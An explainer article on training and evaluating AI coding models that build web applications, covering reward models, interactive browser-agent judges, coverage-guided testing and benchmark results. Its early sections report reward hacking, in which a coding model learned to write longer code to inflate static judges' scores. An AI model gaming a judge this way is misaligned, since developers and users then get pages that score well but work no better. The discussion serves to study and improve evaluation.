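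Training can turn a voter's small bias into a large one in this way. A voter comparing two pages may be slightly swayed by an impressive one. As the coding model produces thousands of pages, training repeatedly moves it towards the features with the highest reward. A developer can replace the reward model with a judge, a model that grades pages from instructions, but the coding model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses too.

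### Longer code for a higher reward

Alibaba's Qwen Team reports this in *The Verification Horizon*, which compares three judges as sources of reward for frontend training. Two were static judges, which scored pages from still images or code without using them. As training went on, the coding model wrote more CSS and JavaScript, which raised the scores the static judges gave. The team calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model earns a higher reward by exploiting a gap between what the judge measures and what people want.

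The third judge used the page before grading it. A planning model received the request and information about the page, and wrote a list of clicks, scrolls and form entries. A program carried out the list in a real browser and recorded the results. The judge graded pictures from the recording and the source code against a checklist. The team planned the actions in advance because an agent that chose each step as it went would have cost more and compounded its errors.

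With this interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test requests were higher than with the static judges. The team also used the judge to train an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus. The model made four attempts at each task, and the judge selected which ones to train on. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on Alibaba's internal human evaluation and from 1509 to 1545 on its automated frontend benchmark.

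The company then added the interactive judge to the training of Qwen3.7-Max. At release, the model ranked fourth in Code Arena, behind only Claude models. No version trained without the judge entered the arena, so the judge's effect on that ranking is unknown.

Chi and colleagues tested a similar idea with rewards learned from real votes. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, one with a reward model that received only each site's code and the other with a reward model that received only a recording of the site in use. To save money, they made the recordings with a simple program that clicked on visible controls at random and typed phrases from a short list. The training used about 14,000 requests and left out games, which random clicking plays badly. Both copies received fixed penalties for sites that failed to build or render.

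On 600 test requests, the copy with the use-based reward wrote 35.7% less code than the copy with the code-only reward. Its builds failed 11.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the other copy. Both gains are useful and do not depend on anyone's taste. The two copies were comparable in overall quality.

The use-based copy's win rate was 6.7 percentage points higher than the original, untrained model's, counting only sites that built and rendered. The verdicts came from an internal judge that Arena had calibrated to its own votes, and no people voted on these sites. By Arena's calibration, the gain corresponds to more than 50 points on the leaderboard, about the gap between first and third place at the end of November. The gain came from a single training run of a small model, and a stronger model might gain less.

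Those 50 points would reflect a real increase in how often the judge predicts people will prefer the pages, but they wouldn't show that more users could complete their tasks. Random clicking may reveal a menu that covers the page or a button that does nothing, but it doesn't test whether an expense entered in the dashboard is still there after a reload. A reward model trained on recordings of random clicking is therefore unlikely to learn to penalise lost data.

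### Rewarding looks and rewarding requirements

Two other training projects used rewards that did not come from arena votes. In *WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the coding model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which could rarely build a working site. The researchers gave it a prepared React project to fill in, so that it did not have to create the build settings and the basic page structure itself. A site that failed the initial checks or the build received a reward of zero. For the others, the reward was:

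```text
reward = visual score (0 to 5)
       + 0.1 if the site produced no errors
       + 0.1 if the model put its reasoning in the required format
```

OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the visual score from screenshots. The score reflected visible signs of function, such as a search box, but not whether the search box worked. An error-free run counted only as much as a tenth of a point on the visual score. The researchers tried giving it more weight, but this generally made the results worse.

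Training had two stages. The model first imitated 600 sites written by GPT-4.1 and then went through reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on 101 tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models for comparison:

| Model | Sites that rendered | Functional success | Visual score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original 7B model | 30.6% | 1.6% | 2.73 |
| After imitation | 30.7% | 20.1% | 3.24 |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 95.9% | 29.2% | 3.94 |
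| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 57.7% | 3.90 |

The reinforcement learning stage raised the share of sites that rendered by 65 points and functional success by 9. This fits the reward, which heavily penalized sites that did not render and scored the rest mostly on appearance. The small trained model got the highest visual score of the 16 models compared, so it would seem to have caught up if judged on appearance alone. But its functional success was only about half that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

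GPT-4o also gave the visual scores in the final evaluation, so the same judge was used to train the model and to test it. Jiang and colleagues compared the reward with the ratings of three experienced developers, who scored 101 sites for function and appearance. The rank correlation was 0.73, so the reward followed human opinion fairly well. A browser agent, also running on GPT-4o, measured functional success by clicking through the sites and checking for specified behaviour. On 119 requests from WebDev Arena, the small model again had a higher visual score than GPT-5, but the researchers could not report functional success because those requests have no test cases.

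*WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tied the reward more closely to the request by turning each task into a checklist of weighted requirements. A separate program built, ran and inspected the finished application, without relying on the agent's account of its work. Some checks were exact, while others used a model's judgement of the page or a comparison with a reference picture. The reward was the weighted share of requirements met, or zero if the application failed to build or render.

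A single reward at the end of a long run makes it hard for the model to learn which steps helped. WebCoder's training therefore divided the run into stages and estimated how much of the checklist the page satisfied after each one. It gave more credit to stages followed by progress and less to those followed by a setback. These adjustments averaged zero across the run, so the final application still determined the run's overall credit.

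The researchers started from Qwen3.8-27B and tested the trained model on their own Webdev-Bench, which has 40 tasks and 1,125 hidden checks. An agent operated each application and graded it. The share of requirements satisfied rose from 64.8% to 72.8%, compared with 65.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. This test closely resembles the training, since both grade an application against a checklist.

Vision2Web is a more independent test because other researchers built it. It gives the agent pictures of a site with several pages, then scores how closely the result resembles them and how well it functions. With training, WebCoder's average rose from 41.1 to 62.4, almost level with Claude Opus 4.8 at 62.5. But a site that the agent fails to deliver counts as zero, and the share delivered rose from 48.5% to 80.3%. Dividing each average by its delivery rate shows that the score per delivered site fell from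 about 85 to 78, so the whole gain came from delivering more sites. The score per delivered site may have fallen because the additional sites were harder. Getting a site at all is a large improvement for someone who needs one, but a vote between two finished pages would not measure it.

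## How can an automated test tell whether an application works?

A person testing the budget dashboard would add an expense, check the total, reload the page and look for the expense again. A benchmark has to run checks like these on hundreds or thousands of applications, each with its own form, buttons and table. The main methods differ in how much they interact with the page.

### Reading the code or a screenshot

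The simplest method is to give a judge the source code, a screenshot of the opening page, or both. A screenshot shows only one state of the application, and although the code covers every state, the judge has to predict what it will do when it runs. The static judge in *The Verification Horizon* scores each checklist item from 0 to 10, with an average of 26 items per task, and is instructed to rely on the code for anything that moves or reacts.

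*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) tested how much screenshots and code help a model judge applications. Models chose the better of two applications from WebDev Arena, and the study compared their choices with those of experts. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 60.6% of pairs when it had only the opening screenshots, 69.6% when it had only the code, and 70.3% when it had both.

A judge that reads code can still give credit for functions that a broken button keeps users from reaching.

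### Running a fixed script

A script opens the page in a real browser and performs actions chosen in advance. According to *Asuka-Bench* (2026), FrontendBench, for example, pairs 148 requests with tests in Puppeteer, a library for controlling a browser from code. Scripts are easy to rerun, but a good dashboard can fail the test because its form is in an unexpected place.

*I-WebGenBench* (2026) has 201 tasks that ask for interactive scientific pages, and it tests the results with a script that does not depend on the layout. The script lists the controls on each page, applies standard actions to them and records any change in the DOM. The models tested reliably produced pages that compiled and looked complete, but struggled to make them behave coherently.

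This method detects dead buttons well. It is weaker at detecting wrong results, because a button that adds an expense to the total twice changes the DOM just as a correct button does.

### Giving a browser agent a checklist

A browser agent can look for the form wherever the model put it. WebGen-Bench uses this method on 101 requests with 647 test cases, according to *WebGen-Agent* (2025). GPT-4o wrote the test cases in ordinary language, based on the requests, and the browser agent WebVoyager carries them out on the finished sites. For the dashboard, a case might be "Add 40 dollars for food and check that the total rises by 40".

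The agent checks only what is on the list. *WebUIProof* measured the share of required interface elements that appear in at least one test. For WebGen-Bench, it was 49% in one comparison and 31% in another, against 97% for WebUIProof's own 3,000 or so tests. A test can include an element and still miss a fault, for example by clicking "Save" without reloading the page to check that the change was kept.

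*WebRISE* takes a more systematic approach to choosing the tests. It turns each request into a graph of the states that the application should have and the transitions between them. Part of the graph for the dashboard could look like this:

| State before | User's action | Required state after |
|---|---|---|
| No expenses | Add 900 dollars for rent | One row, total 900 |
| One row, total 900 | Change the amount to 950 | One row, total 950 |
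| One row, total 950 | Delete the row | No rows, total 0 |

The graph includes requirements the user stated and others the request implies, such as keeping the total consistent with the table. Each transition has its own checks on the DOM or the page's appearance. A browser agent follows the graph and records a verdict with evidence for every transition, so testers can trace a failure to a particular requirement.

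Neither method tests behaviour outside its predefined targets, a limit that Liu and colleagues point out. If nobody thought of negative amounts, for example, neither the checklist nor the graph will include them.

### Whose fault is a failed check?

If the browser agent reports that it could not add an expense, the button may be broken, or the agent may have clicked beside it, run out of steps or overlooked the new row further down the page. The application gets the same failing mark in each case.

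Li and colleagues measured these errors with 502 test cases, each with a page, a task to try on it and a label for whether the task was possible. The browser agent UI-TARS-1.5 tried the tasks on the running pages, while two language models only read the code. The last column below is calculated from the paper's precision, recall and overall accuracy.

| Judge | Evidence | Overall accuracy | Working features it recognised | Broken features it passed |
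|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Use of the page | 75.1% | 70.3% | about 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 75.1% | 90.0% | about 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Code | 73.7% | 93.5% | about 51% |

The three judges were about equally accurate overall, but the browser agent reported 30% of the working features as broken. The code readers rarely made that mistake, but they passed roughly half of the broken features. Benchmarks that rely on such an agent will therefore underestimate how well applications work, and those that rely on reading code will overestimate it.

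*WebUIProof* had an agent grade each case as fully, partly or not completed, and compared its grades with people's on 100 cases from each of three models. The agent gave the same grade as people in 82 to 86 of every 100 cases, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Allowing the agent more steps helped only partly. When its limit rose from 5 steps to 15, errors from running out of steps fell from 6.7% to zero, but errors from failing to find the right element rose from 3.3% to 9.0%.

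Another precaution is to test only tasks that the agent has shown it can complete. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) kept only the original pages on which its agent completed the whole sequence of actions, leaving 103 pages and 871 actions. If the agent later fails on a model's version of a page, the cause is more likely to be the page than the agent. But this filter removes the interactions that are hardest for agents, which may also be hard for coding models to build.

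An agent can also operate the page correctly and still misjudge it. In an example from Li and colleagues, the page was supposed to have a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", but it labeled the row "Presentation". The instructions said to accept equivalent features, and a person did, but both a language model and the browser agent marked the row as missing.

### Exploring first and scoring later

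Some benchmarks let the agent explore freely and grade the application afterwards. This can reveal faults that nobody listed in advance, but it is hard to know how much of the application the agent tried. *WebCraftBench* tracks this with code coverage, a long-established software-testing measure of how much of a program has run. Its process has four stages.

**Adding counters.** A program based on the testing tool Istanbul adds a counter to every JavaScript statement. In simplified form, the dashboard's delete function becomes:

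```js
function deleteExpense(id) {
  count[41]++; expenses = expenses.filter(e => e.id !== id);
  count[42]++; drawTable(expenses);
}
```

If both counters are still at zero after 20 actions, the agent has not deleted an expense. The program failed on only 7 of 6,273 applications, and these went through the other stages without coverage data.

Claude Opus 4.8 then explores the application as a software tester, with instructions to find its functions and try boundary conditions. It reads a simplified version of the DOM, and after each action it receives only the changes, which saves space in its context. It does not see the code or the acceptance criteria.

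The harness recalculates coverage after every action. When three actions in a row add none, it sends the code that has not run to a separate model, which writes a plain-language hint for the exploring agent. For the dashboard, the hint might be "Try deleting an expense". The agent continues until it decides that testing is complete or reaches 100 steps, then summarises the functions it found and the failures it saw.

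**Merging equivalent pages.** The exploration produces many nearly identical page records. A program removes scripts, styles and changeable attributes from each record and replaces dates and times with placeholders. It then merges identical records into one state, so a dashboard with a ticking clock does not produce a new state every second. The user's actions become the transitions between states. The resulting graph resembles WebRISE's, but it describes what the application did, whereas WebRISE's describes what the application should do.

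Judges now use the recorded evidence to give separate scores from 0 to 100 for looks, usability and fit with the request. They receive up to five varied screenshots for judging looks, and the full record of the exploration and the graph for judging usability.

Both of these scores come from three rounds of judging. In the first round, a model lists strengths, and in the second, a model lists defects. In the third, a final judge checks both lists against the evidence and gives a score from 0 to 5. The third round runs five times, and the program drops the highest and lowest scores, averages the other three and multiplies by 20. Scores of 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 4.5, for example, give 3.4 × 20 = 68. Compared with a single round, the three rounds lowered the average score by 15.5 points for looks and 8.5 for usability.

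To judge how well an application fits the request, an agent searches the records for evidence on each acceptance criterion. There are 5,088 criteria, or about 14 per request. The agent answers yes or no for each one and must cite a step, a page record or a screenshot as evidence, and code that never ran does not count.

The exploring agent doesn't see the criteria, so it may never try a function they require. That function then fails its criterion even if it works, which can lower the application's score. The usability score, however, ignores untested paths.

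A smaller test by the Qwen Team suggests that such omissions matter. When the planning model in its interactive judge also received the checklist, the average ratings of two coding models rose by about 15 points on an arena-like scale. But this planner could not react to what happened on the page and had no coverage hints, so the effect may be smaller in WebCraftBench.

### What the coverage hints changed

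Liu and colleagues tested the hints on 360 applications by Claude Opus 5, exploring each one with and without them. They counted the share of each application's functions that ran:

| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median function coverage | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Applications below 70% | 17 | 15 |
| Applications below 90% | 139 | 99 |
| Applications at 100% | 38 | 52 |

The agent already reached most functions without hints, so the median could not rise much. The hints mainly helped with applications where the agent had reached between 70% and 90% of functions unaided.

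The hints hardly changed the number of applications with coverage below 70%. When the researchers inspected those applications, they typically found a fault that blocked further exploration, such as an error on the entry page or a button whose code crashed. A real user would be stuck at the same point. Coverage that stays low despite the hints therefore suggests a fault in the application itself.

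The experiment measured how much code ran, and did not test whether the hints made the final scores more accurate. An application can also have high coverage and serious faults. In the dashboard that lost its expenses, the save function lacked the line that stores them. One click on "Save" runs every line in the function, so it counts as covered even though a line is missing. The agent will notice the fault only if it reloads the page or opens it again.

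### Does using the page make a judge more accurate?

Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues compared judges on 654 pairs of applications. Experts had labelled each pair as a win for one application or a tie, using a rubric because preferences without one were unreliable. In a trial on 100 pairs without a rubric, two experts agreed with each other 65.0% of the time and with the original arena voters 53.0%. With a rubric, agreement between annotators rose to 92.0% on a sample of 50 pairs.

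When grading one application at a time, Li and colleagues' browser agent matched the expert labels on 60.6% of the pairs, and the best static judge matched them on 63.9%. Static judges reached 70.3% when they were given both applications together, but the browser agent wasn't tested that way, so the fair comparison is the gap of about 3 points. People comparing the same pairs reached 84.6%.

Chi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash predicted Code Arena votes more accurately when it was given recordings of the sites being used. Across 6,858 votes, it was right 65.6% of the time with only the code, 67.6% with the code and a screenshot of each site, and 69.1% when it also received recordings of a browser agent taking up to 30 actions on each site.

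One likely reason the results differ is that Chi and colleagues added recordings of the application in use to the code, while Li and colleagues' agent worked without the code. Li and colleagues also tried combining the two, counting an interactive requirement as met if either the browser agent or a code-reading judge passed it. Agreement with the experts rose from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3, which is consistent with Chi and colleagues' result. Chi and colleagues also trained one reward model on recordings alone and another on code alone. The first scored 69.0% and the second 69.7%, so recordings alone were no better than code alone.

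Accuracy also depends on the quality of the browser agent. In another experiment on games, Chi and colleagues kept their reward models the same but replaced the recordings with those of a weaker agent. Accuracy fell by 2.7 to 3.1 points, which is more than Gemini had gained from seeing recordings instead of a screenshot. Li and colleagues had one model plan the tests, an agent from 2025 run them and another model summarise the results. They found that errors accumulated from step to step. Some plans were too vague to separate good applications from bad, and others were so specific that valid designs failed.

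The percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues included ties as a third answer, whereas Chi and colleagues removed them, so guessing would be right half the time. Chi and colleagues also removed sites that failed to build, so the judges had no easy failures to catch.

Even in Chi and colleagues' study, recordings of the application in use did not help every judge. GPT-5.6 Luna predicted votes about equally well with and without them, although it had made the recordings itself as the browser agent. The researchers suspect that Luna is good at judging code and poor at using pictures, since adding even a single screenshot made its predictions slightly worse. The benefit also depended on the type of application. Compared with code and a screenshot, recordings added an average of 2.8 points for simulations and 1.7 for games. Across four judging set-ups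 and seven categories, they led to a statistically significant gain in 14 of 28 comparisons and a significant loss in one.

The gain for trained reward models is less certain because the paper gives different figures for it, though both are small. The introduction reports a rise of two points, from 68.2% with code to 70.2% with recordings added. The main results show a gain of about one point, from 69.7% for a model with the full code to 70.8% for the best model with recordings. The researchers tested both the whole project's code and its main file alone, which may explain part of the difference.

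### Checking stated requirements

Using an application helped more with finding its faults than with predicting votes. Chi and colleagues drew on users' complaints to collect 412 requirements for 222 versions of games that people had built with Arena's agents. If a user complained of falling through platforms, for example, the requirement was that the player can stand on them. A requirement counted as met if the user later confirmed the repair or stopped mentioning the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna proposed the labels and people checked them.

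GPT-5.6 Sol then judged each requirement, once from the code alone and once with the chance to play the game as well:

| | Code only | Code and use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broken requirements identified (323) | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working requirements identified (89) | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two rates | 77.0% | 81.6% |
| Share of all 412 judged correctly | about 69% | about 76% |

The paper's headline figures, 77.0% and 81.6%, match the simple average of the two rates. The last row gives every requirement equal weight. It is lower because most requirements were broken, and broken ones were harder to judge.

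Almost all of the improvement came from finding more faults. Stronger models also found more of them. When they used the application, GPT-5.6 Luna identified 65.2% of the broken requirements, the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra 68.0% and Sol 71.1%. Sol recognised 92% of the working requirements, whereas Li and colleagues' agent recognised only 70% of working features. The tasks differ, but this suggests that newer agents with access to the code less often report their own mistakes as faults in the application.

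Sol still missed 29% of the broken requirements, even though users had noticed these faults and Sol had a list of exactly what to check. Without the list, finding the broken requirements remained difficult whether or not Sol used the application.

### Why a weak judge can still rank models well

*The Verification Horizon* reports a large gap between ranking models and judging individual pages. The Qwen Team had eight models complete 671 frontend tasks, and two static judges scored the results. The team then compared the scores with human evaluations:

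| Judge | Rank correlation across the eight models | Agreement on 15,698 single comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.810 | 40.4–41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 34.2–36.1% |

The ranges cover two versions of the judge's instructions. The paper also reports Kendall's tau, a second measure of rank agreement, which implies that the judges put 24 and 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did.

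The agreement on single comparisons is below the 50% expected from guessing between two pages. Ties may explain this, but the Qwen Team doesn't define the measure or say how it counted ties. If people called many pairs ties, but the judge's averages over about 26 marks were almost never equal, even a good judge would have low agreement. The figures therefore can't be compared with Chi and colleagues' 69.1%, which excludes ties.

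A judge can be unreliable on single pages and still rank models well, because random errors average out over many tasks. Suppose a judge gives the better of two models the higher score on 55% of tasks, and its errors on different tasks are independent. On one task, it is little better than a coin toss, but over 671 tasks it has about a 99.5% chance of favouring the better model more often than the other. The same judge would be nearly useless for checking whether a particular dashboard works.

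Changing the judge can also shift the scores while leaving the rankings mostly intact. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash regrade the records that Claude Opus 4.8 had graded for 17 models. Of the 136 pairs of models, 130 kept their order, but the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7. A usability score of 70 would thus be well above average with Opus as the judge and below average with Gemini.

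Small differences between models may be noise, even with a single judge. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, the Qwen Team's interactive judge graded the same recordings of Claude Opus 4.7's pages five times, and the model's rating varied by 22.5 points. More tasks would reduce this variation but would not correct an error that the judge makes every time. For example, a browser agent that cannot drag objects will fail every working application that depends on dragging, and models that build many of these applications will rank too low.

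## How often do current models deliver a working application?

In JoyFrontBench, Qiao and colleagues scored the same applications both by their individual parts and as a whole. On average, the applications earned 87.7% of the available credit for parts that worked, but only 51.5% of the applications passed as a whole.

### What counts as success in JoyFrontBench

Each of the 100 problems consists of tasks, such as completing a money transfer, and most tasks have several criteria. Before any model began, the researchers worked out the steps a user must take to reach the main goal. They made a criterion mandatory if it checks that one of these steps works or that the step's result is correct afterwards, for example after a reload. A task with at least one mandatory criterion is a core task.

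An application succeeds if it meets three conditions in the same run:

1. It builds and runs.
2. It meets every mandatory criterion.
3. It meets at least 80% of all the criteria in each core task.

The third condition often requires an application to meet every criterion of a core task. A task with four criteria fails if the application misses one, because three out of four is only 75%. In the benchmark's 30 public problems, 86.6% of core tasks have so few criteria that the application must meet all of them.

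The main results come from the other 70 problems. Each model built every application three times from scratch. GPT-5.5 judged the applications by operating them in a browser and had to give evidence for every verdict. A separate program sent a verdict back if the evidence was missing or unsuitable, for example when a claim about behaviour rested only on reading the code.

The researchers ran five models in two open-source harnesses, OpenHands and OpenCode. All columns below are for OpenHands unless marked otherwise.

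| Model | Task score | Core tasks passed | Application success | Application success in OpenCode | Problems with mixed results over three runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 89.6% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 56.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.0% | 82.6% | 56.7% | 45.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 82.3% | 55.7% | 46.7% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.8% | 80.2% | 47.6% | 35.7% | 51.4% |
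| GLM-5.3 | 83.6% | 72.8% | 40.0% | 49.1% | 51.4% |
| Average | 87.7% | 80.2% | 51.5% | 46.8% | 48.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest task score but ranks third in application success, though the top three are practically tied. Each success rate comes from 210 runs, so its 95% margin of error is about ±7 points even if the runs are independent.

### From 80% of core tasks to half of applications

Requiring every core task in an application to pass lowers the success rate quickly. If an application has three core tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of passing, the chance that all three pass is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

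This is close to the measured 51.5%, but it is only an illustration, because the problems have different numbers of core tasks and faults in one application often share a cause. If a model's core tasks always passed or failed together, 80% of its applications would succeed.

The financial dashboard that scored 90.48% shows how little a serious fault can lower the score. Five of its seven tasks scored 100% and two scored 66.67%, so the average was (5 × 100 + 2 × 66.67) / 7 = 90.48%.

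The first low-scoring task concerned invalid amounts. When the tester entered −5, the minus sign disappeared without an error message, and the application showed a prompt to confirm a transfer of $5.00. The other concerned the effects of a valid transfer, which raised the dashboard's "Transfer" category from $120.00 to $132.34 but left the budget view at 49% used. Together, the two faults lowered the task score by less than 10 points but caused two of the four core tasks to fail.

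Such cases are common. On the public problems, 32.3% of the unsuccessful runs had a task score of at least 90%.

### Serious and minor failures

An application can also fail because of flaws that many users would accept. One model's animation of an octopus playing the drums met all six mandatory criteria, but the octopus's arms did not taper and the drums did not move when the sticks hit them. These flaws put two core tasks below 80%, so the application failed despite a task score of 87.5%.

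Qiao and colleagues sorted the unsuccessful runs on the public problems by cause:

| Cause | Share of unsuccessful runs |
|---|---:|
| Only mandatory criteria failed, as in the financial dashboard | 54.4% |
| Only the 80% condition failed, as in the octopus animation | 28.6% |
| Both kinds of failure, in different core tasks | 17.1% |

Based on these shares, removing the 80% condition would raise the success rate on the public problems from about 51% to about 65%. About a third of runs therefore failed at something the researchers considered essential. With a threshold of 75% instead of 80%, the success rate would be 58.2%, and with a threshold of 90% it would be 44.9%.

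Some faults recur across models. Five models each built a financial dashboard three times, and in 13 of the 15 dashboards a transaction did not update everything that depended on it. Usually the transaction list and the balance changed, but a chart, budget or total did not.

Another problem involved fields that take their values from a template until the user changes them. Restoring the template's value should also reconnect the field to the template, but in 13 of 15 reports the application failed to do this. The screen could show the correct value while the application still treated it as one the user had set, so neither a screenshot nor a quick try would reveal the fault.

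### The same model can succeed once and fail the next time

On average, a model in OpenHands succeeded in all three runs on 26.9% of problems, failed in all three on 24.6%, and had mixed results on 48.6%.

If every run had the same 51.5% chance of success, about 75% of problems would have mixed results. The observed share is lower, which means that some problems are reliably easy or hard for a given model. Kimi K3 comes closest to the equal-chance pattern, with mixed results on 65.7% of problems. It and GPT-5.6 Sol have about the same success rate, but Kimi K3 succeeded three times in a row on only 20% of problems, compared with 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

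The harness also affects the results. GLM-5.3 rose from last of the five models in OpenHands to second in OpenCode, while Kimi K3 fell from second to fourth. Four models scored higher in OpenHands, perhaps because runs there were longer. On the public problems, OpenHands runs averaged 59 minutes and 9.5 million tokens, compared with 40 minutes and 6.2 million tokens in OpenCode. Each score has a margin of ±7 points, so some of the score differences could be due to chance.

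### How reliable are the verdicts?

Some of the variation between runs may come from the judge, GPT-5.5. Qiao and colleagues had two people independently check 726 criteria on the public problems, with a third settling disagreements. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched the human ones on 83.5% of the criteria, and its scores were about 3.6 points out of 100 higher.

Errors on single criteria matter more when an application has to meet all of them. If the judge's errors were independent, its verdicts on six mandatory criteria would all match people's only about 34% of the time. Some errors don't change the result, because an application with another real fault fails anyway, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. But the researchers did not check the verdicts on whole applications against people's, so the 51.5% is less certain than the number of runs suggests.

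### Why visual quality scored lowest

JoyFrontBench also sorts its tasks into eight capabilities. Visual quality had the lowest score for every model, averaging 70.5%, while response to clicks and other input averaged 95.3%. The two are scored differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that models are worse at looks than at function.

For some presentation tasks, the judge compares the page with a reference page and gives it 1 point if it is better, 0.5 if it is the same and 0 if it is worse. A leading coding model built each reference application, and people had the application's faults repaired until the reviewers accepted it. A page as good as the reference therefore earns 50%, while a button that works as required earns 100%.

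By a rough calculation, this rule could explain the whole gap. The public problems have 26 visual-quality tasks, and the human check covered 15 comparisons. If those are all the comparisons, they make up about 58% of the visual tasks. If the remaining tasks scored 90%, as most other capabilities did, the comparisons would need to average only about 56% to produce the overall 70.5%. That average would mean the models' pages were slightly better than the references.

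The published scores cast some doubt on this explanation. Half points for ties should often produce totals ending in a half, but all five models' visual scores correspond to whole numbers of points out of 195 (65 tasks with three runs each). Either ties were rare or they were counted differently for this table. Comparing the models is more informative, because they all faced the same references. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 59.5%.

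### A similar gap in browser games

Browser games show a similar gap between parts and whole. *GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 47 browser games, with one attempt at each. Every game had to include functions that let a test reset it, load a particular situation, make a move and read the current state. A test could therefore start just before the end of a game and check whether the winning move wins, without playing the whole game.

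Across nine combinations of model and harness, the highest average pass rate on the behavioural checks was 93.2%, but no combination passed every required check in more than 26 of the 47 games (55.3%). Some of the failed games may have been playable, because the required checks also cover the test functions and search the code for expected patterns.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 18 games in each of two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Only ten of those games were the same, where about seven would overlap by chance. Since each game had only one attempt per harness, the difference could come from the harness or from ordinary variation between runs.

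### Vibe Code Bench: databases, login and payments

JoyFrontBench covers only frontends, while *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tests complete applications, including the backend. Its 100 specifications describe personal tools, products for a new business and internal company software. One example is Zeeter, a site where users sign up, post short messages, follow one another, and like and comment on posts.

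The agent works in a version of OpenHands for up to five hours. Supabase provides a database, login and file storage. The agent also has a test version of the payment service Stripe and a program that catches outgoing emails. Of the 100 applications, 28 include payments, email or both.

A browser agent then carries out 964 workflows, averaging about ten steps each. A workflow for a social site might be to create an account, publish a post, comment on it and sign out. Under the original rule, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded. An application's score was the share of its workflows that passed, and a model's score was the average over 50 test applications.

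The 90% rule allowed for small errors, but it could also let a workflow pass despite an important one. If a user filled in nine fields of an order correctly and the tenth step showed that the order was never saved, the workflow would still pass.

In the first paper, from March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of 16 models, at 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.6%. External services made the work much harder. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.3% on applications without payments or email and 29.6% on the seven that needed both.

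Only 8.8% of the applications built by the five best models passed every workflow, and 12.8% passed none. If workflows had passed independently at these models' average rate of about 56%, fewer than 1% of applications would have passed all of their roughly nine workflows. Failures therefore tend to cluster in the same applications, so multiplying average pass rates can underestimate how often a whole application works.

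Tran and colleagues also measured how much scores vary. Three models each built six applications five times, and the browser agent separately regraded one set of applications five times. Differences between builds accounted for 74% to 93% of the variation, depending on the model, and regrading accounted for the rest. Many of the mixed results in JoyFrontBench therefore probably also reflect real differences between the applications a model delivers.

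### The newest scores

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), the company's current results page, replaced the 90% rule on 23 November. A workflow now passes only if every step succeeds. When Vals AI regraded the applications that models had already built, all scores fell.

These are some of the 53 results listed on 3 December:

| Model | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
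| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 | 41 min |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | $19.73 | 61 min |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 | 24 min |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 | 48 min |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 78.6% | $7.92 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.5% | $35.77 | 96 min |
| MiniMax-M4 | 76.4% | $3.22 | 36 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 74.6% | $0.58 | 16 min |
| Qwen 4 Max | 74.1% | $41.40 | 70 min |
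| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 71.5% | $7.49 | 50 min |
| Ergo 1.0 | 66.0% | $2.16 | 27 min |
| Mistral Large 4 | 63.7% | $11.72 | 50 min |

The leading score has risen by about 22 points since March, even though the rule is now stricter. Price doesn't predict scores well. GPT-6.2 Sol scored four points lower than Fable 5.2 at about a seventh of the cost, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored nine points lower at about a fortieth.

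The ranking of the top models is uncertain. In the March paper, the best models' scores had standard errors of 4 to 5 points because each score was an average over only 50 quite different applications. If the errors are still that large, the five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that one builds better applications than the other.

A score of 83.5% is the average share of tests that an application passes, not the share of applications that work. Vals AI notes that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

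The choice of judge can change such scores greatly. In the March paper, people checked 1,401 steps in 18 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge at the time, agreed with them on 86.4% of steps, close to the 88.6% to 93.6% agreement between people. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36.1%.

Vals AI has since switched to a newer browser agent and added a second judge. This judge reviews every failed check and can correct failures that were the browser agent's mistake. It does not review passed checks, so a check still counts as passed if the browser agent overlooks a fault.

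Another benchmark suggests that models improved quickly in the first half of the year. In early 2026, *ViBench* found that Claude Opus 4.6 built fully correct applications on the first try 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 42% of the time. By May, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the benchmark's tasks across 24 applications and GPT-5.5 86.5%, according to Georgian's *Vibe Check*. The May figures seem to count tasks instead of fully correct applications, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Georgian created the benchmark with Replit, which sells an app builder and uses ViBench to test its own product about ten times a week.

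### What typically goes wrong

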